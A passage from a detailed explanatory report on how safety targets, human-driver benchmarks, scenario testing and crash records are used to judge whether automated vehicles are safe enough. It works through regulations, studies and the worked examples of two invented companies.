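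Suppose Alder accepts one serious injury per million hours from unnecessary hard braking. Testing this directly would take 3 million hours. Alder estimates that someone is standing in 50% of cases, that a standing passenger falls in 10% of those, and that 1% of falls cause serious injury. That is one serious injury per 2,000 unnecessary braking events, so the shuttle may brake unnecessarily once in 500 hours, and 1,500 hours of testing without such an event would be enough. Birch starts with the same limit and the same 50% estimate, but estimates that 20% of standing passengers fall and that 5% of falls cause serious injury. That is one serious injury per 200 events, so its shuttle may brake unnecessarily only once in 5,000 hours, and Birch needs 15,000 hours of testing without such an event.

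Both tests are far shorter than 3 million hours, but one is ten times as long as the other because of two estimates. Like exposure ratings, these shares can depend on how the system drives. If several kinds of behaviour can cause the same injury, their contributions must also be added. Betschinske and colleagues note that the method does not account for the uncertainty in each share.

Engineers can also split a failure into parts. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified example of a car on a straight road with occasional stationary obstacles. The target is less than one collision in 100,000 kilometres. If the car meets less than one obstacle per 100 kilometres and detects more than 999 in 1,000 of them in time, the collision rate is below 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per kilometre, which meets the target.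 Engineers can study the obstacles and the detection system separately. If they have 97.5% confidence in each estimate, they have at least 95% confidence that the car meets the target.

A direct test would take about 300,000 kilometres without a collision. Showing the detection rate with 97.5% confidence would require the system to detect about 3,700 obstacles without a miss. At one obstacle per 100 kilometres, that would take about 370,000 kilometres on the road, which is longer than the direct test. Testing detection saves time only if engineers place obstacles on a test track or reuse recordings, and then they must assume that these obstacles are as hard to detect as real ones.

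Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including these two. They found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing. A draft of ISO/TS 5083 that they quote avoided the calculation for level 3 systems by suggesting that a "similar amount" of real-world driving to that used for current driver assistance systems "seems appropriate". Two companies could interpret that differently, and driving that amount wouldn't show that either had met a numerical target.

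Combining the results requires further choices. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* recommends multiplying crash probability, consequences and exposure for each scenario in the ODD, then adding up the results. Ciuffo and colleagues also describe combining the remaining risks into one total and comparing it with a threshold. But they caution in the same guidance that simply adding up remaining risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because the relevant cases tend to be rare and unusual. An authority would need to see how a company handled those cases before relying on the total.

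### A common target or one for each use

The best argument for a common target is that it protects everyone equally. A pedestrian has no say in whether an approaching vehicle counts as a bus or a taxi, and it would be hard to justify letting one be eight times as dangerous as the other. A common target also stops companies from looking for the most dangerous comparable service to use as a benchmark. It is easier to explain to politicians and the public, and *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes being easy to explain to them as an important requirement for an assessment.

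The best argument for use-specific targets is that a single target for all uses could keep out vehicles that would save lives. Suppose Birch's shuttle caused 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. It would fail the footnote's target, but if each shuttle replaced one city bus with the French death rate, deaths would fall by about 62%. Ciuffo and colleagues also note that the footnote's figure describes the transport system as a whole, not particular vehicles, uses or operating conditions.

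That argument holds only if the comparison is fair. If Birch needed five small shuttles to replace each bus, their combined death rate would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, almost twice that of the bus. The target for each use should therefore reflect the transport people would otherwise use, and for passenger services it should include the risk per passenger kilometre. A separate limit on the risk to pedestrians and cyclists would prevent a company from offsetting extra danger to them with greater safety for passengers.

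*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) notes that "safe enough" is an argument and not just a number. This is a good reason to ask companies for their reasoning, but it doesn't require each company to choose its own number. There is a stronger safety argument for use-specific targets, and an authority could set them by publishing one reference rate for each type of service, specifying the unit, region and years of data. DGITM's report shows that much of the necessary data already exists, at least in France. Alder and Birch could still argue for a different target for their shuttles, but they would have to justify departing from the same reference rate.

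## The human driver used as a benchmark

A company can also define "safe enough" by comparing its ADS with a good human driver instead of choosing a death rate. UN Regulation 157, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and the new UN Regulation 185 all use a "competent and careful" driver as the benchmark ("careful and competent" in the UK Act). Such drivers still differ in how early they notice a hazard and how hard they brake, so Alder and Birch can choose different benchmark drivers.

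### "Competent and careful" in three legal texts

In Britain the phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from the law on human drivers. For example, a UK government policy paper lists a proposed defence that would protect people who have just taken over from an ADS if they drove as well as anyone could reasonably expect of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply this standard to one piece of driving after the event, but an engineer needs to know in advance what such a driver would do in thousands of situations.

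The description of the benchmark driver in UN Regulation 157 developed in stages. An early presentation by Ciuffo, of the European Commission's JRC, used "attentive human driver". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) quotes a version of the regulation with "skilled and attentive", and the current series of amendments, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), uses "competent and careful". Under the current text, the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A simulated driver helps determine which collisions are preventable, but it covers only three events: another vehicle cuts in, another vehicle pulls out to reveal an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The regulation applies to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so Alder can't use it to find out how a careful driver passes a cyclist.

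The UK Act requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commissions, which advised on the law, had considered this standard and two others: a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Respondents disagreed about which to choose. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes that automated vehicles have a level of safety "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers. It places such drivers above the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, but does not specify how far above. A 2025 call for evidence also produced no clear definition.

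UN Regulation 185 requires an ADS to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", but describes this as a general concept. UN News shortened the phrase to "competent human driver", which could change its meaning. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as having excellent driving skills. Under that interpretation, a driver who is competent but not careful might brake skilfully but too late.

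None of these texts specifies whether the ADS must match the driver in every situation or only overall. Suppose Birch's shuttle reacts faster than any human to a child running into the road, but misunderstands a police officer's hand signals. It might have fewer crashes in total than careful drivers would, but still cause some that any of them would have avoided. Birch could call it safe based on the overall comparison, while Alder would fail it by comparing each situation separately.

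### The two driver models in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 includes two computer models of the competent and careful driver, without ranking them. Companies can take guidance from either. Both models can brake but not steer.

The regulation's "Performance model 1" reacts after a fixed delay. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. The model ignores a car in the next lane while the car's centre stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its lane, because drivers normally wander that much.
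2. Once the car moves further, the model takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, or 1.15 seconds in total.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. This is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

A cut-in counts as preventable if the simulated driver avoids the collision, and the ADS must then avoid it too. Other cut-ins count as unpreventable, although the regulation expects an ADS to avoid some of those collisions anyway. The regulation bases the simulated driver's values on attentive drivers using driver assistance systems, so the benchmark may not be an unaided human. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) points out that the regulation gives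 no sources or reasons for these values, though Japan's car manufacturers' association has published some background.

"Performance model 2", the fuzzy safety model, comes from *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano et al., 2022). The model predicts where both vehicles are heading and checks whether their paths could meet. It then calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The defensive-driving score rises when the vehicle is no longer driving defensively, and the crash score rises when a crash is imminent. While the crash score is zero, braking increases in proportion to the defensive-driving score, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². Once the crash score is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s². This simulated driver can therefore start slowing gently long before the fixed-delay driver brakes.

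### How a small change reverses the verdict

Suppose Alder and Birch also each develop a motorway lane keeping system. The system is driving at 90 km/h when a car doing 54 km/h starts to move into its lane, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The fixed-delay model starts timing when the car leaves its 0.375-metre zone, at which point the gap is 22 metres.

To avoid a collision, the simulated driver must match the other car's speed before the gap is gone. The gap needed is

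G = v(t + 0.3) + v²/(2a) − 0.015a,

where v is the closing speed, t is the delay before braking starts, and a is the full braking in m/s². The 0.3 seconds and the small last term account for the 0.6 seconds in which the braking builds up. With the regulation's values, G is 10 × 1.45 + 100/15.2 − 0.1, or about 21 metres.

| Simulated driver | Delay | Full braking | Gap needed | Verdict with a 22-metre gap |
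|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation's values | 1.15 s | 7.6 m/s² | 21.0 m | Preventable |
| Slightly slower reaction | 1.30 s | 7.6 m/s² | 22.5 m | Unpreventable |
| Weaker braking | 1.15 s | 6.0 m/s² | 22.7 m | Unpreventable |

The regulation's simulated driver avoids hitting the car by about a metre. With an extra 0.15 seconds of delay, or with weaker braking, the same driver hits it at a relative speed of about 10 km/h. A worse simulated driver gives the same ADS an easier standard to meet. Companies could have good reasons to choose weaker braking. The 0.774 g figure assumes a road friction of 1.0, and the regulation allows companies to add friction as a parameter, so Birch might assume a wet road where Alder assumes a dry one.

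The regulation also has a direct rule for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision is greater than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. This has the same structure as the calculation above, with a delay of only 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². The rule applies if the other car keeps a constant, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

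This rule and the fixed-delay model can give different verdicts on the same cut-in. Assume the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, both cars are 1.8 metres wide, and the other car moves sideways at 1 metre per second. If the gap is 20 metres when the car leaves its zone, the time to collision at the lane marking is 1.225 seconds. That is just above the rule's threshold of 1.183 seconds, so the system must avoid the crash. The fixed-delay driver needs a gap of 21 metres to avoid it, so under that model the crash is unpreventable. The rule presumably takes precedence, because it is a requirement and the model is guidance. But if the other car slows down as it merges, the rule no longer applies and the company must again choose a model.

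### Testing the models against real drivers

Olleja and colleagues were apparently the first to test the two models on dangerous situations that real drivers had faced. They took 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers in everyday driving. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements, removed the volunteer's braking, and let each model drive instead. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 simulated events ended in a crash.

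| | Volunteers | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a reaction | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking | – | 0.5 s later than the volunteer | 0.7 s earlier than the volunteer |
| Braked while the other car was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model crashed in three cases where the other car moved sideways quickly. A human driver can see that a fast lane change is urgent, but the model waits 1.15 seconds whether the other car swerves or drifts slowly. These three crashes matter most for approval because a company using this model could classify them as unpreventable, although an ordinary driver had prevented each one.

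The fuzzy model, by contrast, can brake too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the volunteer, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. In an earlier test by Mattas and colleagues on drone recordings of normal motorway traffic, it often reacted to vehicles that never left their lane. A benchmark that brakes at the first small movement may avoid crashes that no careful human could. Holding an ADS to that benchmark might improve safety, but it would require the ADS to be better than the driver the regulation describes.

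The volunteers may not have been a suitable comparison. About 66% of them were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed American drivers, and younger drivers tend to notice hazards later. The researchers had also removed events involving distraction, which skews the sample towards safer drivers. Overall, they think the volunteers were closer to average or somewhat below-average drivers than to careful ones. If so, a competent and careful model should react earlier than the volunteers did, which makes the fixed-delay model look worse and the fuzzy model's early braking more defensible. Choosing near-crashes also excluded drivers who crashed, but only three of the 685 events originally selected were crashes, so this probably made little difference.

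Another weakness of the timing comparison is that some of the half-second gap may come from how the researchers defined a reaction. They counted a volunteer as reacting once the car slowed at 0.2 m/s², which a driver can do just by lifting off the accelerator, though the three crashes don't depend on this definition.

Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as the other car's sideways speed, and checking the results against near-crashes and crashes as well as normal driving. Even better models would still need a description of the cut-in. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* notes that Regulation 157 reduces its three events to particular sets of parameters without further consideration, and compares how the driver models perform on recorded events and on simplified versions of them. For example, a description with a single sideways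 speed would leave out a driver's hesitation halfway through a lane change. Alder and Birch could therefore use the same model and still disagree about the same recording.

### Describing good driving instead of simulating a driver

The alternative, which the UK has chosen, is to list what good drivers do and check whether the ADS does it. People in the government's public workshops and most respondents to its call for evidence found it easier to describe careful and competent driving as behaviour than as a crash rate. The Department for Transport grouped their answers into vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. It turned these into draft principles and added others that apply only to automated vehicles, such as staying within their design limits. The agency that runs British driving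 tests has also worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt the examiners' framework to automated vehicles.

The Dutch approval authority, RDW, is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping systems, the systems for which Regulation 157 provides its models. RDW defines the competent and careful driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. That is probably a much higher standard than the UK's draft, which uses nearly the same phrase to mean drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules.

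Lists of behaviours cover far more of driving than three motorway events. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise simulation tests for concentrating on collision avoidance, and propose a framework that also assesses driving quality, both in single scenarios and overall. But a list leaves more to the assessor's judgement. Under one draft UK principle, vehicles should respond to hazards "proactively". Outside a school, Alder's shuttle might slow to 10 km/h whenever children are on the pavement, while Birch's might keep to 20 km/h and brake as soon as a child turns towards the road. Both companies could call their shuttle's response proactive. The fixed-delay model gives every laboratory the same answer for the same cut-in and settings.

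Passing a driving test is also weaker evidence of safety for an ADS than for a person. Someone who drives sensibly in a test can usually recognise a fallen tree as well, but an ADS might pass the same test and fail to detect the tree. The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be collectively as safe as those drivers, though it acknowledges that automated vehicles differ from humans and may introduce different risks. A behavioural assessment therefore needs to be supplemented with other evidence.

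Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes a method by Tejada and colleagues in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving. The researchers then express acceptable behaviour as formulas, such as a range of following distances. So far they have demonstrated the method only for following another car on a motorway, and covering Europe's full variety of scenarios and driving cultures would take far more work.

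### The UN guidance drafted in 2026

Regulation 185 will have a non-binding guidance document, and its passage on this benchmark changed during 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the UK proposal of 31 May that started the discussion. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept of a competent and careful driver, taking national differences into account. They may use a reference driver, a set of behaviours or another approach.

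A revised draft for the July meeting, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, calls the driver a "technology-neutral comparator", allows companies to combine approaches, and presumes that none is better than the others. Under the draft, the choice may depend on the company's safety concept and the structure of its argument, and a company that uses data on a population of drivers should select, process and interpret the data appropriately. The complete guidance document went to the UN's vehicle regulation forum in November 2026, with adoption planned for March 2027, so the wording could still change.

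This draft would do little to reduce variation. If Alder uses the fuzzy model and Birch uses a list of behaviours, an authority following the guidance can't reject Birch's method just because Alder's is stricter. Companies will also tend to choose the approach that suits their system. The sentence on data might exclude the worst choices, such as a comparison group that includes drunk drivers, but companies can still interpret "appropriately" in many ways.

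It would, however, make the variation easier to see. An authority could read Birch's explanation and ask why its driver takes 1.3 seconds to react when Alder's takes 1.15. For now, this is better than making the fixed-delay model compulsory. If the UN had done that, companies would agree more often, but they would be using a benchmark driver who crashes in situations where ordinary people do not.

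To make the explanations comparable, authorities could also publish a set of recorded situations and ask every company which collisions its competent and careful driver would avoid. A company with a behavioural approach would have to state what its list requires in each situation. Alder and Birch could keep their own methods, and the authorities would still learn which company's driver set the higher standard.

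### Allowing for national driving conditions

Careful driving depends partly on the country, and Regulation 157 already reflects this. Above 60 km/h, its systems must keep the local minimum following distance, and they may move aside to form a corridor for emergency vehicles only where national rules or common practice require it. An ADS that ignored local practice could be dangerous even if its reactions were excellent, because other drivers would not expect its behaviour. The draft UK principles therefore call for data from comparable locations and from British drivers. Olleja and colleagues' volunteers, for instance, drove on American roads, where infrastructure differs and crash rates are higher than in Europe as a whole.

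Researchers are also building models that include such differences. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) describes BERTHA, a European project whose driver models are meant to reflect the diversity of human driving. It lists cultural influences among the factors.

"National specificities" could become a reason to accept worse driving. If drivers in one country commonly follow too closely, a benchmark built from their data could permit an ADS to do the same. Countries that apply a UN regulation recognise each other's approvals (Inside Global Tech, 2026), so a system that one authority had compared with drivers in its own country might go on sale where careful drivers behave differently.

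Authorities can limit this risk by treating the simulated driver separately from the surroundings. Traffic rules, road layouts, weather and the habits of other road users vary between countries, so the benchmark should vary with them. Authorities have much less reason to let the simulated driver's attention or reaction time vary, since an alert person in Lisbon can presumably brake as quickly as one in Oslo. The approval form for Regulation 157 already has a table where the manufacturer declares which countries' traffic rules the system has been assessed against. A similar table for Regulation 185 could show which countries' conditions a company had included in its benchmark, and a second authority could ask for more evidence before the vehicle arrived on its roads.

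## Tests, scenarios and crash records as evidence

Suppose Alder and Birch agree on a target of one serious injury per million operating hours. Road testing alone would take too long to show that a shuttle meets this target, so they rely on selected test scenarios, mostly in simulation, and later on crash records from the road. Both kinds of evidence involve so many choices that the companies could reach opposite conclusions about identical shuttles.

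*Workshop Report* (Greer, Griffor and Wollman, 2019) describes an early attempt to find a common measure of safety. More than 110 people from industry, universities and government discussed two basic approaches: testing a vehicle against precise rules for safe driving, and estimating its safety from how often it behaves unsafely over millions of miles. Companies still combine the two differently.

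### Scenario-based assessment, step by step

Scenario-based assessment replaces most ordinary driving with selected situations. ISO 34502 offers a framework for this, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, link to SOTIF. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* explains how to carry out a similar method that a UN working party is developing. In outline, the work has five steps, and each leaves the company a free choice:

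1. The company describes its ODD as a set of scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Free choice: how broad each scenario is, and which weather and light it includes.
2. It draws matching scenarios from databases, which may contain experts' suggestions, accident data and recordings of everyday driving. Free choice: which databases to search, and which results to keep.
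3. It estimates how often each scenario occurs. Free choice: where and when someone recorded the driving data.
4. It divides the scenarios between simulation, test track and public road, and runs them. Free choice: the simulator, the variations of each scenario and the number of repeats.
5. It checks each result against a pass threshold, or combines the results into one risk figure. Free choice: the threshold, and the method of estimating injuries.

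The third step alone can change the verdict. In this invented example, Alder and Birch test identical shuttles in the same simulator, and both assume that one crash in ten causes a serious injury. But Alder takes its frequencies from a city centre and Birch from a campus.

| Scenario | Crashes per encounter | Encounters per 1,000 hours (Alder / Birch) | Serious injuries per million hours (Alder / Birch) |
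|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 1 in 1,000 | 20 / 4 | 2.0 / 0.4 |
| Cyclist crosses the road | 1 in 10,000 | 50 / 50 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.5 / 0.9 |

Alder misses the target of one serious injury per million hours, and Birch meets it. Birch's figure may be correct if its shuttle never leaves the campus. If both shuttles are going to the same city centre, Birch has used the wrong data. An authority could notice this only by asking where the frequencies came from.

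### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of the ODD that the tests represent, and there are several ways to measure it. If Birch lists 100 types of scenario and tests 95 of them, it can claim 95% coverage. But if the five missing types are rare and dangerous, the same tests might cover 99% of the shuttle's driving time but only half of its risk.

A list of scenarios drawn from recordings also depends on chance. A scenario that occurs on average once in 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in 1,000 hours of recordings. Two databases of that size will each lack many rare scenarios, and the missing ones will differ.

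Liu and colleagues chose to test 14 driving skills related to crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in one Michigan county. This is a sensible way to choose tests, but a vehicle with all 14 skills would not necessarily avoid 63.3% of crashes, because each crash type can happen in many ways that the tests leave out.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes choosing a sufficient set of scenarios as one of the largest practical challenges. The European project SYNERGIES is developing measures of coverage for this purpose. Until there is an agreed measure, an authority could ask every company to report its coverage by scenario type, driving time and share of known crashes.

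### Whether to believe a simulation

Simulated results depend on models of the sensors, the vehicle and other road users. According to the *Operationalization* paper, test results have value as evidence only if the company has also validated its tools, including the scenario database and the track equipment. The paper does not specify how to validate them, so Alder might require simulated and measured stopping distances to agree within 5%, while Birch accepts 20%. For a shuttle that brakes from 25 km/h at 4 m/s², a 20% difference is about 1.2 metres, which can determine whether it hits someone.

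A simulation can also leave out part of the ADS. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tests that bypassed the perception software and gave the ADS the exact position of every road user. An ADS tested this way never overlooks a cyclist, so its crash rate reflects only its decisions. An authority shouldn't compare that rate with one from a simulation that includes camera images.

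Simulated traffic is also hard to validate. Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. But the researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to match real crash statistics, so the close match mainly shows that the adjustment worked. It is weaker evidence that these drivers would react realistically to an ADS that drives unlike a person. The researchers also had no real data on traffic density, speed or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

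Rule-makers are starting to address the credibility of simulations. The draft UN guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, covers frameworks for judging them. A draft standard from the China Road Traffic Safety Association (2025) requires a credibility assessment for simulated tests of traffic-rule compliance. Checks like these would make evidence more comparable if they also set common tolerances. Without them, Alder and Birch could both report a "validated" simulator after meeting very different standards.

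### Where to set the pass threshold

Even within one regulation, some thresholds are much clearer than others. The *Operationalization* paper gives three examples from UN Regulation 157. The rule on following distance includes a measure and a limit, so each test has a clear result. To apply the rule against foreseeable and preventable collisions, the company must first work out which collisions qualify. The third rule is that the system "shall aim" to keep the vehicle stable in its lane. The regulation sets no limit for this, so the manufacturer describes what the system does and the authority can make spot checks.

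The number of repeats also affects how hard the threshold is to meet. Suppose a shuttle has a 1% chance of crashing each time it runs a test, and a single crash means failure. It has a 61% chance of passing all 50 tests if it runs each once, but only 22% if it runs each three times. A company that reports "no collisions in 50 scenarios" should therefore also report the number of runs.

Companies can also disagree about whether a near miss is a failure. In Liu and colleagues' study, the ADS passed the test for vehicles drifting into its lane because it never hit one, but the researchers classed its behaviour as aggressive in 51% of runs. If Alder counted those runs as failures and Birch did not, they would report opposite results from the same recordings.

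### Which crashes count

Crash records avoid the problems of simulation, but they are available only once the vehicles are on the road. Using them also requires choosing which crashes to count, how many miles to divide them by, and which human drivers to compare them with.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the most useful data. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (July 2026) reports results from Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, which covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver. It also reports results from an independent study of Waymo by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The last column of the table below converts each reduction into a ratio.

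| Crashes counted | Source of the figure | Reduction compared with human drivers | Human rate divided by Waymo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | Waymo | 94% | 17 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | Waymo | 93% | 14 |
| Any injury | IIHS | 81% | 5 |
| Reportable to the police | IIHS | 68% | 3 |

Waymo does much better on all four figures, but its claim that its taxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver" fits only the first two. Some of the difference between the figures may be real, because an ADS may be better at preventing severe crashes than at avoiding minor bumps from other drivers. Still, a company that counted only serious injuries would look far better than an equally safe one that counted every police-reportable crash.

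Cleaning the data also changes the result. IIHS discarded about 25% of the reported Waymo crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or would not have been reported to the police. If it had kept them, the 68% reduction would have been about 57%.

Under-reporting of human drivers' crashes makes an ADS look worse by comparison. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes by human drivers, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported. Suppose police records show four crashes per million miles for human drivers in a city, and Alder's shuttle has five, all reported. Alder's crash rate seems 25% higher than the human rate, but if the true human rate is eight, Alder's is about 37% lower.

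Road type matters in a similar way. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles on busy streets and one on quiet streets, and both companies' shuttles have 25% fewer on each. If Alder drives only on busy streets, its shuttles have 3 crashes per million miles. If Birch splits its miles equally, its shuttles have about 1.9. Birch appears much safer, although the two shuttles are equally safe on the same street. Each company needs to compare its vehicles with human drivers on the same mix of roads.

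Other operators publish too little data for such corrections. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report incidents involving automated driving, but its database doesn't include the miles driven. Waymo shares its mileage voluntarily, and according to Axios, other companies do not. If one operator reports 20 crashes and another reports 200, outsiders can't tell which crashes more often per mile without knowing their mileage. Liu and colleagues found that the details of test protocols at Waymo, Cruise and Aurora were also largely inaccessible, although each company had published some information about its safety processes.

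Even if small operators publish everything, they may have driven too few miles for their crash records to show much. At the Michigan crash rate of three per million miles, a vehicle exactly as safe as the average human driver has a 55% chance of driving 200,000 miles without a crash. A clean record of that length is therefore weak evidence that Birch's shuttle is safer than a human driver.

### Common rules for crash records

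The most useful remedy is a simple requirement that every company disclose its mileage, which IIHS wants NHTSA to impose. Mileage broken down by city and road type would be more useful than a single total, which wouldn't account for companies driving on different streets. Researchers want robotaxi reports to record airbag deployments and use established injury scales, as other federal crash databases do. Waymo supports better reporting requirements, and an industry association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation has stalled in Congress.

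ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems* is a working draft that recommends practices for judging an ADS by its record after deployment. If the final version specifies how to choose a human comparison group and correct for under-reporting, two analysts with the same data should get similar answers. The practices will only be recommendations, though, and analysts will still lack any mileage data that a company keeps secret. The draft also excludes near misses and simulation, so it will be of little help in judging a small fleet with few crashes.

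### Sharing scenarios

Companies could at least draw the scenarios for their pre-launch evidence from the same source. Several databases already exist, including SafetyPool, StreetWise, ADScene and scenario.center, but they have different structures and often cover only one region or country. The European project SUNRISE developed a common interface for searching several of them at once. Another project, SYNERGIES, is extending this to record each search so that someone else can reconstruct it later.

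If Alder and Birch both searched for pedestrians near parked vehicles and Birch's set was half as large, an authority could use that record to see whether Birch had left out a database or narrowed its search. The authority could also run its own search and require both companies to test the results.

Companies using shared scenarios must still determine how often each one occurs on a particular route and what counts as a pass. Sharing is also difficult because companies want to protect their data, and another organisation will have to maintain the system after SYNERGIES ends in 2027. Work on common rules continues outside SYNERGIES. Xinhua's *China-led intl standard for autonomous driving test scenarios released* (2025) describes a new international standard for evaluating test scenarios, and a UN task force on exchanging scenario information will hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026.

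### A common behavioural test

A more ambitious remedy is for an independent tester to give every company's vehicle the same test. Liu and colleagues propose a two-part test that requires no access to the vehicle's software.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test and covers the 14 skills mentioned above. For cars cutting in, the researchers took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the vehicle would have to brake for each combination of gap and speed difference. They excluded trivial cases and those that required harder braking than any they had observed from human drivers. They then chose 36 of the remaining cases, with more from the dangerous end of the range. The vehicle attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides once.

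The researchers' 95% confidence level depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The other part of their test showed that software can fail more abruptly than they assumed.

The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate. The vehicle drives laps through simulated traffic on a copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Since crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, the simulator identifies the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest threat and makes it more likely to do something dangerous. The researchers then correct for this with a weight for each lap:

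crash rate per lap ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × c(xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

Here n is the number of laps, and c(xᵢ) is 1 if lap i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability of that lap's traffic movements in ordinary driving, and q(x) is their probability in the test. If drivers run a red light once in 100,000 crossings in ordinary traffic but once in 100 in the test, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

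Liu and colleagues put Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system, through both parts in simulation. It passed six of the 14 skills. These are some of the results:

| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
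| Respond to a vehicle turning left | 99 | 55.6% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |

The collision rates are more informative than the verdicts, because a system that crashes in 2.6% of left turns gets the same verdict as one that crashes in most of them. The passes also need explanation. In 81% of runs, Autoware overreacted to cars cutting in, and unexpectedly hard braking can cause a rear-end crash.

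In about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was one per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan. The researchers also found faults they had not been looking for. In one small roundabout, the vehicle got stuck when another car was in a particular position relative to it. This happened in only some merges, so the competency test could miss this sort of abrupt failure if it lay between two cases that the vehicle passed. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

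Autoware's result is so poor that flaws in the human benchmark hardly matter. If the Michigan records missed half of all crashes, Autoware would still crash 500 times as often as human drivers. But the same correction would move a system from 50% above the human crash rate to 25% below it. Judging a system close to human performance therefore requires a more accurate benchmark.

The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software on the real track. They used a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms, with five cases for each of two skills that Autoware had failed. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases. This shows that a tester can examine a commercial car without the manufacturer's help, but it is weak evidence of how safe the car is. A system that failed a random 45% of such cases would still pass all five cases for one skill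 about 5% of the time.

Because only Autoware took the full test, the study can't show whether the test would rank two good systems correctly, or whether a second laboratory would get the same result. Another laboratory might also classify different cases as impossible if it used recordings from a different country.

### Fixed tests and training for the test

Critics of common tests argue that the tests cover too few situations and that companies can train for them. The most detailed evidence comes from *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, who worked at Waymo. Waymo has an interest in how others test its vehicles, but the paper describes practical problems that any tester would face.

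The team tested Waymo's ADS on some of the hardest existing track tests for driver assistance systems. In one, a dummy child emerges from behind parked cars. The ADS detected the dummy before it was hidden and slowed down, and it also slowed for an upcoming junction, so the emergency the test was meant to create never happened. So the team added obstructions, covered the track's signs and deleted part of the junction and a stop sign from the vehicle's digital map. In a cut-in test, they reduced the gap from 7.5 metres to as little as 3. The ADS avoided a collision in every run, with or without the changes.

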